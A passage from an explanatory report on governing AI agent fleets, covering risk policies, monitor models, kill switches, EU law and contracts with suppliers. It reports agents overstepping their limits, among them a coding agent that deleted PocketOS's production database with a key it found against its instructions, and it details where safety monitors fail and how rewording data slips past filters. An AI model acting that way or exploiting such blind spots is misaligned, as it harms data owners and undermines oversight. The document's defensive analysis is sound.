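One of the paper's example policies applies to the client file. Each data source has a sensitivity level, and the ledger records the highest level the agent has accessed. When the agent tries to send something outside, the policy scores the action by dividing that level by the maximum level. If the client file is level 3 out of 4, the email scores 0.75. If the agent had opened only public material at level 0, the same email would score 0. The company decides which scores let the action through, which pause it for a person's approval, and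 which end the task.

For most policies, Kaptein and colleagues replace the full history with a few values that software updates after every step, such as the highest sensitivity level, the number of steps taken and whether a person has given approval. This keeps the check fast. Rewording the data got most leaks past the format-matching filters described earlier, but it doesn't work here, because the ledger still shows level 3 after the agent has turned the file into a friendly paragraph.

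However, the rule can't distinguish one email from another. Once the agent has opened the client file, a message to the broker about next week's meeting also scores 0.75. An agent that works all day will eventually access sensitive data, and from then on every outside message needs approval. Starting a fresh agent for each task would help, as it does with context leakage.

Limits are harder to enforce when one agent hands work to another. If the agent passes its summary to a sub-agent that sends the email, the sub-agent's own path contains no client file. Kaptein and colleagues say that at least the highest sensitivity level should be passed between an agent and its sub-agents, but they leave open how much else should be. The ledger also has to be up to date. In the version their company, Kyvvu, is building, updates can arrive late when many agents act at once, so two agents might both get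 past a limit, as with the simultaneous goodwill payments.

Several policies apply to each action, and the paper combines their scores into the chance that at least one is broken:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₘ)

If twenty policies each return a low score of 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64, which could block an action that no single policy would block on its own. The formula treats the policies as independent, and the scores aren't really probabilities yet. Kaptein and colleagues say Kyvvu's version uses them as measures of severity because nobody has enough labelled traces to calibrate them. They recommend running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. That seems wise for any company, since the paper contains no experiments and all three of its writers are affiliated with a firm that sells the product.

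### What a path policy cannot express

A path policy can only check the steps that pass through it. If the agent writes a script that opens the file and sends the email, and the script runs as one step, the policy can't link the two actions. An agent that can run code may also be able to call an outside service without going through the policy. The environment where the code runs has to prevent both problems, by blocking network access or by treating each call the script makes as a separate step.

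In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) review 24 sources on agents and governance and offer four questions for deciding how a rule should be enforced. Can software observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough to apply automatically? Is there time to intervene without spoiling the task? Could someone tell afterwards whether the rule was followed? A rule that passes the first three is a candidate for automatic enforcement, while one that fails any of them but passes the fourth is better left to an audit.

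Applied to some rules the insurer might have, the questions give these results:

| Rule | Main obstacle | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above €5,000 without approval | None | Software, before the payment |
| Agents use health data only for the claim it came with | The purpose may not be clear when the agent opens the file | Audit of later use |
| Letters to customers must be fair | Nobody can define "fair" precisely enough | Human judgement |
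| The model's supplier keeps no customer data | The insurer can't observe the supplier's servers | Contract and choice of supplier |

The questions are simple, and Koch and Wellbrock have no new data showing that using them improves anything. But the questions do prevent the common mistake of assuming that software can enforce a rule because the rule is important. The claimant's unpaid €300 also fails the test, because no information available in January showed that the payment would lead to a rejected invoice in March.

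### Checking several agents' actions together

A path policy decides on one proposed action at a time. When several agents are about to act, a company could compare the combinations and pick the best one that is acceptable. Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI*, propose a system called CAMCO that does this. For *n* agents in situation *s*, it looks for the actions a₁ to aₙ that solve this problem:

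maximise Σ Uᵢ(s, aᵢ)

subject to Φ(a₁, …, aₙ) = 1, Σ Rᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ τ, and aᵢ ∈ Fᵢ(s) for every agent

Here Σ means a sum, not the ledger in the path policy. Uᵢ is the value of agent *i*'s action and Rᵢ is its risk. Φ is 1 only if the combination satisfies every shared policy, τ is the maximum total risk the company accepts, and Fᵢ(s) is the set of actions that agent *i* is allowed and able to take.

For example, suppose a company runs two agents with two options each and accepts a total risk of up to 5. The payments agent can pay now (value 10, risk 4) or check the invoice first (value 8, risk 1). The letters agent can send a full letter (value 6, risk 3) or a short one (value 5, risk 1).

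| Payment | Letter | Total value | Total risk | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | Full | 16 | 7 | No |
| Pay now | Short | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Check first | Full | 14 | 4 | Yes |
| Check first | Short | 13 | 2 | Yes |

The best combination is to pay now and send the short letter. If a shared policy also requires the full letter with any unchecked payment, that combination is no longer allowed, and the best remaining choice is to check first and send the full letter.

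With many agents there are too many combinations to list, so CAMCO searches by penalizing risk. Each agent proposes the action with the highest Uᵢ − λRᵢ, where λ is the penalty per unit of risk. Software replaces any forbidden proposal with the closest permitted one and adds up the risks. If the total is too high or the actions break a shared policy, λ rises and the agents propose again. In the table, a λ of 0.6 leads directly to the value of 15. A λ of 1 makes both agents switch to their cautious options, which have a total value of only 13, so the search can overshoot. If the search hasn't succeeded after a set number of rounds, it stops, and the system uses an arrangement already known to be safe or asks a person.

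Pasupuleti and colleagues tested this in simulations of payment approval, payroll changes and software deployment, with three to five agents and 500 runs in each. The table gives the range across the three.

| Method | Joint actions that broke a policy | Runs with no acceptable combination found | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 18.6–31.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules that reject bad actions | 0% | 8.4–18.6% | 65.8–74.6% |
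| Each agent prices its own risk | 3.8–9.4% | 2.6–5.8% | 89.3–93.4% |
| CAMCO | 0% | 0.8–2.0% | 92.1–96.8% |

CAMCO accepts a combination only after checking that it breaks no policy, so the absence of violations isn't really a finding. Plain rules also had no violations. The simulations do suggest that looking for an acceptable alternative preserves much more useful work than refusing. This may well carry over to real systems, though it is hard to say how much. The simulated agents came with numbers for value and risk, whereas an insurer would have to invent a number for the value of a polite letter. The method also relies on every agent having a default action with no risk, but doing nothing about a claim is risky when a deadline is close.

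### Can risks be added?

The threshold's reliability depends on how accurately the sum measures total risk. Pasupuleti and colleagues acknowledge that real risks depend on one another and that adding them may understate risks that compound. But if Rᵢ is the expected loss from agent *i*'s action, and that loss doesn't depend on what the other agents do, the expected losses add up exactly, even when the agents tend to fail together.

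Adding scores underestimates the harm when it comes from a combination. The two customer tables that together reveal who buys glucose monitors might each score almost nothing alone. Their sum would also be small, so somebody has to write the combination into the shared policies. Addition can also overstate harm. If two agents send the same diagnosis to the same wrong recipient, the second message does little further harm.

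An expected loss also doesn't show how bad a single day could be. Suppose ten agents each have a 1 per cent chance of losing €10,000. The expected loss is €1,000 whether or not their failures are linked. If they fail independently, the chance of losing the full €100,000 at once is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If they are copies of one design and the same letterhead confuses all of them, that chance is 1 per cent. A company that could not survive losing €100,000 should set a separate limit on what agents of one design can do at the same time.

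### When another model does the checking

Many harmful actions break no written rule, so companies that make coding agents have added a second model that checks each risky action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the fullest account. In auto mode, actions that only read files skip the check, and so do edits inside the project folder. The second model checks everything else. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and reasons at length only if that decision is to block.

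| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised, such as using a password it happened to find. Because there were only 52 cases, the monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a code change as consent to overwrite the shared history.

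The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the monitor into a bad decision, and found that restoring both the explanations and the results made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. Leaving them out works for catching deleted files and copied passwords, but it would work less well for the insurer, because a monitor that never receives the invoice can't detect that €18,400 is wrong. The marketing audit described earlier also depended on this kind of context.

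Anything that monitors a sub-agent can mistake the orchestrator's instruction for a user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over, and this check can block the handoff. Anthropic also checks the sub-agent's actions before its results go back, but that check only attaches a warning.

### What false alarms and delays cost

The hypothetical fleet of 200 agents performs 6,000 actions an hour. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the monitor would block about 24 harmless actions an hour. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the monitor would also stop about five of the six dangerous actions each hour. Only about five of the 29 blocks would then be justified, and a smaller share if dangerous actions were rarer.

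In Anthropic's system, most false alarms do little harm because the agent receives the refusal and tries another route. But the system stops an agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that never did anything wrong would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions on average, or roughly a week at 30 actions an hour. A company with long-running agents would therefore have to restart or reset them occasionally.

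Delay seems a smaller problem. If each check took 0.43 seconds, as in the marketing audit, an agent performing 30 actions an hour would lose about 13 seconds of each hour. The delay would matter more for an agent that issues hundreds of quick commands, which is one reason to exempt harmless kinds of action from checks.

### How far to trust the monitor

Besides its experiment with human testers, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the monitor. The monitor may account for only part of this difference, because users choose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task, and a model graded the sessions.

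An outside laboratory paid by Anthropic tested the system against prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models. This is weak evidence that the monitor works, because fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded even without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time with no reviewer and just under 6 per cent with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

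BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test, which used 128 scenarios with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a job or deleting old branches, where the authorised target sat next to an unauthorised one. The system missed 81 per cent of the unauthorised actions and blocked nearly 20 per cent of the permitted ones. The monitor missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised actions sent to it, and the overall figure was higher because others were treated as routine and never reached it. These scenarios are far more confusing than ordinary work, but they show that a monitor is weakest where a request is vague, and people often make vague requests.

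OpenAI's reviewer has a similar boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or refuses actions at the edge of the sandbox, the restricted area where the coding agent works. According to OpenAI's documentation, this reviewer doesn't check routine actions that the sandbox already allows. The insurer's payments agent makes transfers as part of its permitted work, so a monitor set up this way would never review them.

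Shared blind spots are a further concern, since Anthropic's monitor and agent come from one maker and Kim and colleagues found more similar mistakes among such models. A study described in The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* found that models acting as judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Adding more monitors helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. A standard formula gives a sense of how that happens. If every pair of *n* judges has the same correlation ρ in its errors, the panel is worth

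*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges come down to two when ρ is 0.44, and a hundred such judges would still be worth only 2.2.

But those judges all read the same sentences, and monitoring an agent is different from judging logic. The agent's mistake often comes from putting completion of its task first, and a monitor without that task may not do the same, even if it is the same model. A company could measure this by planting errors, as it would with human reviewers. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to working systems, and it has designed the monitor never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside. For the insurer, a fixed refusal seems a better way to protect health data than a model's assessment of each email.

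### Caps, expiry and shutdown

Since some harmful actions will get past every check, a company also needs limits on how far the harm can spread. The number of agents is an obvious place to start. If every agent may start *b* sub-agents, and the chain may be *d* levels deep, the total is:

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

If each agent can start five sub-agents, a single request can produce 31 agents with two levels of sub-agents and 781 with four. Spending limits fail in the same way as the goodwill credits if each agent has its own. With €50 each, 781 agents could spend €39,050. The limit works if sub-agents draw on their parent's €50, because starting more of them then doesn't raise the total.

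A cap on steps keeps an agent from repeating itself for hours. One policy from Kaptein and colleagues raises the violation score with every step until it reaches 1 at a set maximum number of steps. Such a cap could have ended the OpenAI run described in California's complaint sooner.

Shutting down an orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop the sub-agents it has started, especially if they run on another platform. The company needs a record of which agent started which, and a way to cancel all their credentials together. If each sub-agent's credential depends on its parent's, cancelling the orchestrator's credential disables all the others. If cancellation fails, the agents can keep acting until their credentials expire. The fleet that performs 100 actions a minute could take up to 1,000 more actions with credentials that last ten minutes, or 144,000 with credentials that last a day.

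Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause damage. The agent might have marked a claim as paid but not yet sent the transfer, and a transfer the bank has already received will still go through. The shutdown procedure should therefore list unfinished tasks for someone to check.

### Staged changes, and what happened at PocketOS

Software can make some harm easier to undo by delaying the point at which it becomes permanent. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a customer's systems for review and applies them only after the customer confirms. It also keeps deleted data for 48 hours. In April 2026, one customer found that these protections didn't cover every way of making changes.

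PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single deletion command to Railway, which hosted the volume. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups with it, so PocketOS lost access to both in nine seconds.

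The project's instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. A model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of why it acted, including the later explanation that Crane quotes as a confession, but the rest of the case doesn't depend on it. Crane had created the key only to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account and didn't expire soon. Railway's API, the interface that other programs use, carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. Crane says Railway offered no narrower keys. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits the design made the broadest one the easiest to choose. Either way, a key limited to web addresses would have stopped the deletion, whatever the model decided.

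The data turned out to be recoverable. At first PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, which matches what was known early on. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered the database and that PocketOS had all its data back. Railway keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

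PocketOS was lucky that these copies existed and that Railway was willing to use them under public pressure. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread about a volume deleted eleven days earlier, an employee told the customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Railway announced on 1 May, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that API deletions would have the same window. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it, and the company should test this before it needs the backup.

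### Where rollback ends

Even a good undo function works only for a limited time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the 48-hour window has closed. A company that relies on this window needs an alert for every large deletion, including at weekends.

Restoring old data also discards newer work. Railway's *Postgres backups restores* warns that restoring a backup removes any backups made after it. If the insurer restored its claims database to Friday's state on Monday, it would lose the claims that arrived over the weekend and the record of any payments made then. The bank would still have sent the money, and an agent reading the restored database might send it again. Reversing individual changes is therefore usually better, but it requires an audit log of what each agent changed.

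None of this works for data that has left the company. If the agent at PocketOS had emailed the rental customers' details to a stranger, Railway's spare copies would not have helped. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but it has no such remedy for a claimant's leaked diagnosis. The insurer can therefore set fairly loose limits on an agent that edits a draft, as long as the old version is kept, and should put its strictest limits on agents that can send anything outside the company.

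## Who is accountable, and what do current rules require?

Suppose the claimant's diagnosis ends up in an email to a stranger. One company trained the model that wrote the email. Another built the agent and decided how much of the file to include in each handoff. The insurer gave the agent access to email, and one of its employees approved the message. Any of them could have prevented the leak, so each can blame the others.

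According to the first version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the organisation that deploys agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. That seems right from the claimant's point of view, since she gave her data to the insurer and has probably never heard of the other companies. But the insurer can't retrain the model or redesign the agent, so preventing another leak may depend on someone else.

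### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own tests, and whatever customer data its contracts let it keep | The model's training, and when a new version replaces an old one |
| Agent supplier | The agent's design, and its traces if the supplier hosts it | Prompts, tools, default settings and the approval screen |
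| Deploying organisation | Its own records, audit logs and complaints | Which tasks and data the agents get, their limits, and the number of reviewers |
| Individual user | Whatever the screen shows | The request, the approval and, if there is one, the stop button |

The party that sees a problem often can't fix it. The insurer receives the complaint about the leaked diagnosis, while the model's developer may never hear of it. Responsibility for prevention should therefore go to whoever could have both known about the problem and changed something. By this test, ServiceNow bears most of the responsibility for the automatic linking of agents in Costello's demonstration, because it chose the default, though a customer that has read the warning and left the feature on bears some too. The clerk who approved the email isn't responsible if her screen didn't show the recipient.

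IMDA also suggests how to divide the work inside the deploying organisation. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set minimum protections, and users attend training and report faults. This division is useful, but it doesn't clearly assign responsibility for rules that span several agents, such as the $200 cap on goodwill credit. The insurer should name an owner for each shared rule as well as for each agent.

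### What official guidance recommends

IMDA's framework is one of two official texts from 2026 that give detailed advice on running agents. The other is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has also issued a concept paper on the narrower subject of agent identity.

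None of these texts is law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's announcement, describes the framework as guidance. The Five Eyes text carries a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice. A company breaks no rule by ignoring them, though a court or regulator might use them to judge whether it took reasonable care.

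Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its text in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again in June. The new version adds risks that arise between agents, and treats agents from outside suppliers as a risk factor because the customer may have little visibility into them or control over them. The Five Eyes guidance dates from 1 May, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was still directing organisations to it in late July.

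The table compares the two texts. Singapore's entries on inventory and permissions come from the January version.

| Subject | Singapore | Five Eyes agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Each agent has its own identity, which may be tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent | A registry of approved agents, which staff regularly compare with the agents actually running. Unregistered agents get no access |
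| Permissions | Only the tools and data the task needs, and no more than the user's own permissions | Only what the task needs, with a check at every request and expiry times on delegations |
| Human approval | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, with regular audits of how well the reviewers do | Before high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent |
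| Logging | Actions, decisions and interactions | A unified log of all exchanges between agents, which the agents can't write to |
| Agents acting together | Warns of miscoordination, conflicting goals, collusion, and behaviour that tests of single agents can't predict | Warns of cascading failures, and recommends testing agents together and analysing the whole system |

The texts agree on most practical measures, but they differ on whether the insurer should run its fleet at all. The Five Eyes agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the medical agent, whose job is to read hospital letters. Singapore's framework treats access to sensitive data as one factor that raises the risk, and the organisation weighs that risk against the benefits. The Five Eyes agencies also give detailed advice on high-stakes actions,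 so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend.

Version 1.5 includes a case study of how a company might do this weighing. Dayos sells agents that automate office work, and uses one to handle its own IT tickets. It scored each type of ticket by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't work on the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

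The tiers are sensible, but Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible. This is doubtful because somebody may read sensitive data before the company withdraws access. The insurer would do better to put any request to access medical files in the middle tier.

The Five Eyes agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human when the stakes are high. But agents with shared blind spots may agree on a mistake, so the rule would work better if each agent had to check a different source.

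The agencies also recommend monitoring everything from user prompts to the agents' internal reasoning. The resulting log would help an investigator, but it would also contain personal data, and binding law in the European Union limits what the insurer may keep in it.

### What EU law requires

The two laws that matter most to the insurer are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates the use of personal data by any means.

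*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act, but most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas. The list includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't include paying claims, so the high-risk rules may well not apply to the insurer's three agents. They probably would apply if the insurer used the same agents to set the claimant's health premium for next year.

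For a high-risk system, the Act divides duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do this |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
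| Use | Supply instructions | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it presents a serious risk |

These duties don't apply yet. Many older papers give August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law known as the Omnibus has since postponed it. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as health insurance pricing, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

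A deployer can also become a provider by accident. If a company changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk, the Act gives that company the provider's duties. Such a change would usually take a project and a budget with ordinary software, but an insurer's employee might make it by asking a general-purpose agent to rank health insurance applicants by expected cost. The insurer therefore needs limits on what staff may ask its agents to do, as well as a list of the agents it bought.

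The GDPR already applies, however the AI Act classifies the system's risk. Its purpose limitation rule requires the insurer to collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Its data minimisation rule allows the insurer to process only what those purposes require. Giving the payments agent the diagnosis is therefore hard to justify, even if the message never leaves the company. The same rules apply to logs. The insurer can record that the medical agent opened a letter at 9:04 without copying the letter itself, and can restrict access to any full trace it has to keep.

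The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any data processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and it lists large-scale use of health data as an example. An insurer that uses agents to process thousands of medical claims would almost certainly have to do one. The assessment is a good place to record which data each agent may pass to which other agents.

Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects a person, which could include refusing a claim. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If a decision relies on health data, the company needs explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also protect the person's rights, which normally means letting her contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

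These rules may still apply when a clerk approves each refusal. European data protection authorities have said that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk with 36 seconds per claim might not meet that standard. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agent's recommendation to refuse a claim might count as one for the same reason.

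Regulators have begun to address AI agents specifically. *Agentic AI*, a post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, reports that the French data protection authority has published a note on agents and that its British and Spanish counterparts have also commented on them.

### Does existing law suffice?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can follow defined roles. An agent that picks its own tools and starts sub-agents strains all three assumptions.

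Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. A later version of the system, at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Users found the agent easy to manipulate. The failures came from many decisions over time, so each sale might look like a small commercial misjudgement and no single output contains the whole failure. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's measures of performance, such as accuracy, are a poor fit for this kind of work.

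Their second concern is that many companies contribute to one agent and each knows only part of what it does. The Act relies on providers passing information down the chain, but a model developer can't describe risks that depend on tools the insurer adds later. They also find that the Act does little to keep personal data within its proper context when an agent works across several settings. Enforcement is also difficult because the Act splits it between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise.

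One argument for relying on existing law is that legal duties fall on companies and people, so a court can hold an insurer to its contract without first deciding what an agent is. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The GDPR's principles likewise apply to any software that moves personal data. New rules could also become outdated quickly, as the AI Act did when agents spread before its high-risk duties had begun. On security, the Five Eyes agencies similarly recommend that organisations manage agents within their existing frameworks, but they also warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

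Existing law seems better at establishing who owes the claimant a remedy than at helping anyone discover that she needs one. The Air Canada case was simple to prove because one company's chatbot had given one passenger a wrong answer and he had a screenshot of it. The claimant who lost €300 has only a rejected invoice. If the insurer's claims agents fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the Act's logging duties won't help her. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles, which gives the insurer a reason to keep records of how personal data moves, but it doesn't require a record of every rule that a payment triggers in the claims software.

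This gap is narrower than the one Gardhouse and colleagues describe, and a narrower law might close it. Such a law could, for example, require any company whose agents make payments or decisions about customers to keep a record linking each outcome to the agents and rules that produced it. Keeping this record would be expensive for small companies, and the record would need privacy protections.

### When another organisation's agent is involved

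So far, the insurer has been able to inspect and change every agent in its fleet. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the least common governance that the agents' operators can rely on:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Its own claims agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | A claims platform that insurers and hospitals share |
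| Open environment | No central authority | A customer's personal assistant contacts the insurer over the internet |

Reid and colleagues argue that with each tier, the deploying organisation has less access to the controls and new kinds of failure appear. Under federated governance, many of these failures come from conflicting incentives. For example, a company that earns a fee for every overcharged invoice it finds has a reason to configure its agent to find many. The insurer could fix its own badly configured agent in an afternoon, but it has to persuade or pay another organisation to change theirs.

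A contract with a single supplier comes closest to the federated tier. Suppose the insurer hires a supplier to check foreign hospital invoices. At 9:00, the medical agent is supposed to send the supplier's agent the invoice for the broken wrist and a one-page letter, but it also attaches the claimant's complete medical history by mistake. The supplier's agent sends the pages to an outside translation service, saves a note about an old back operation in its memory, and replies at 9:04 that the invoice is correct. An employee of the insurer notices the mistake at 11:00.

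| Task | What the insurer can do alone | What it needs others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what happened | Read its own log, which shows the file it sent and the reply | The supplier's log shows the translation service and the saved note |
| Revoke access | Cancel the supplier's credential for the insurer's systems | Only the supplier can cut off its agent's access to the copy |
| Repair the damage | Correct its own claim file | The supplier must delete the note and the copy, and the translation service must delete its copy |

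The insurer's log is accurate but has a four-minute gap. Even if the supplier hands over its log, the two may be hard to match, because the insurer uses claim numbers and the supplier uses job numbers. Including a shared reference in every handoff would easily solve this. The supplier may also refuse to release a full trace because it contains other customers' data, so the parties should agree beforehand on an extract the supplier can share.

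Revoking a credential only prevents future access. If the supplier's agent had been fetching files from the insurer's system, cancelling its credential would stop it from fetching more. But the insurer sent the file, so there is no access to revoke. A short-lived credential wouldn't have helped either, because the supplier would still have its copy after the credential expired.

Repair is harder still, because the supplier's agent may already have used the information. If it has marked the claimant as likely to exaggerate back claims, deleting the medical history won't remove the mark. Next year the agent might question her physiotherapy invoice, and neither company would connect this with the mistaken attachment. The supplier would have to find everything its agents derived from the file, which requires a record of where each note came from.

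The GDPR gives the insurer rights against the supplier. If the supplier handles the data on the insurer's behalf, it may act only on documented instructions, needs authorisation before it brings in another processor, and must report a data breach to the insurer without undue delay. The insurer generally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An agent that picks a translation service while it works may have brought in a processor that nobody authorised, and the supplier can prevent that by restricting its agent to approved services. The insurer may have a right to deletion but no way to delete the file itself, so it may have to take the supplier's word that every copy has gone.

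The contract is therefore the insurer's best chance to regain some control. The first version of IMDA's framework recommends agreeing on security, performance and data protection with outside suppliers, and checking whether their products offer narrow credentials, an identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and access. If these are missing, the customer can choose another product or withhold sensitive data. The insurer should add to the contract the shared reference number, a deletion deadline that covers memory and subcontractors, and a contact who can halt the supplier's agents at any hour. It should also give the supplier its own contact, since OpenAI sent its notice of the Medicare breach to an address for public tip-offs.

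A shared platform could do some of this for all its members. Its operator could require common reference numbers, suspend an agent that misbehaves, and pass a deletion request to everyone who received the file. The members would then depend on the operator to act quickly and fairly, and the platform would be an attractive target for attackers.

None of these arrangements exists in the open tier. Suppose an agent emails the insurer, says it is the claimant's personal assistant, and asks for her claim file. The insurer may be unable to tell which company runs the agent or whether the claimant authorised it. Data protection law still applies to the insurer, and probably to the company behind the assistant, but the insurer has no contract with that company and nobody to call if something goes wrong. The claimant has a right to a copy of her own data, so refusing every such request isn't a good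 answer. The insurer could instead put the file in its customer portal and use the contact details it already holds to tell her she can download it there.
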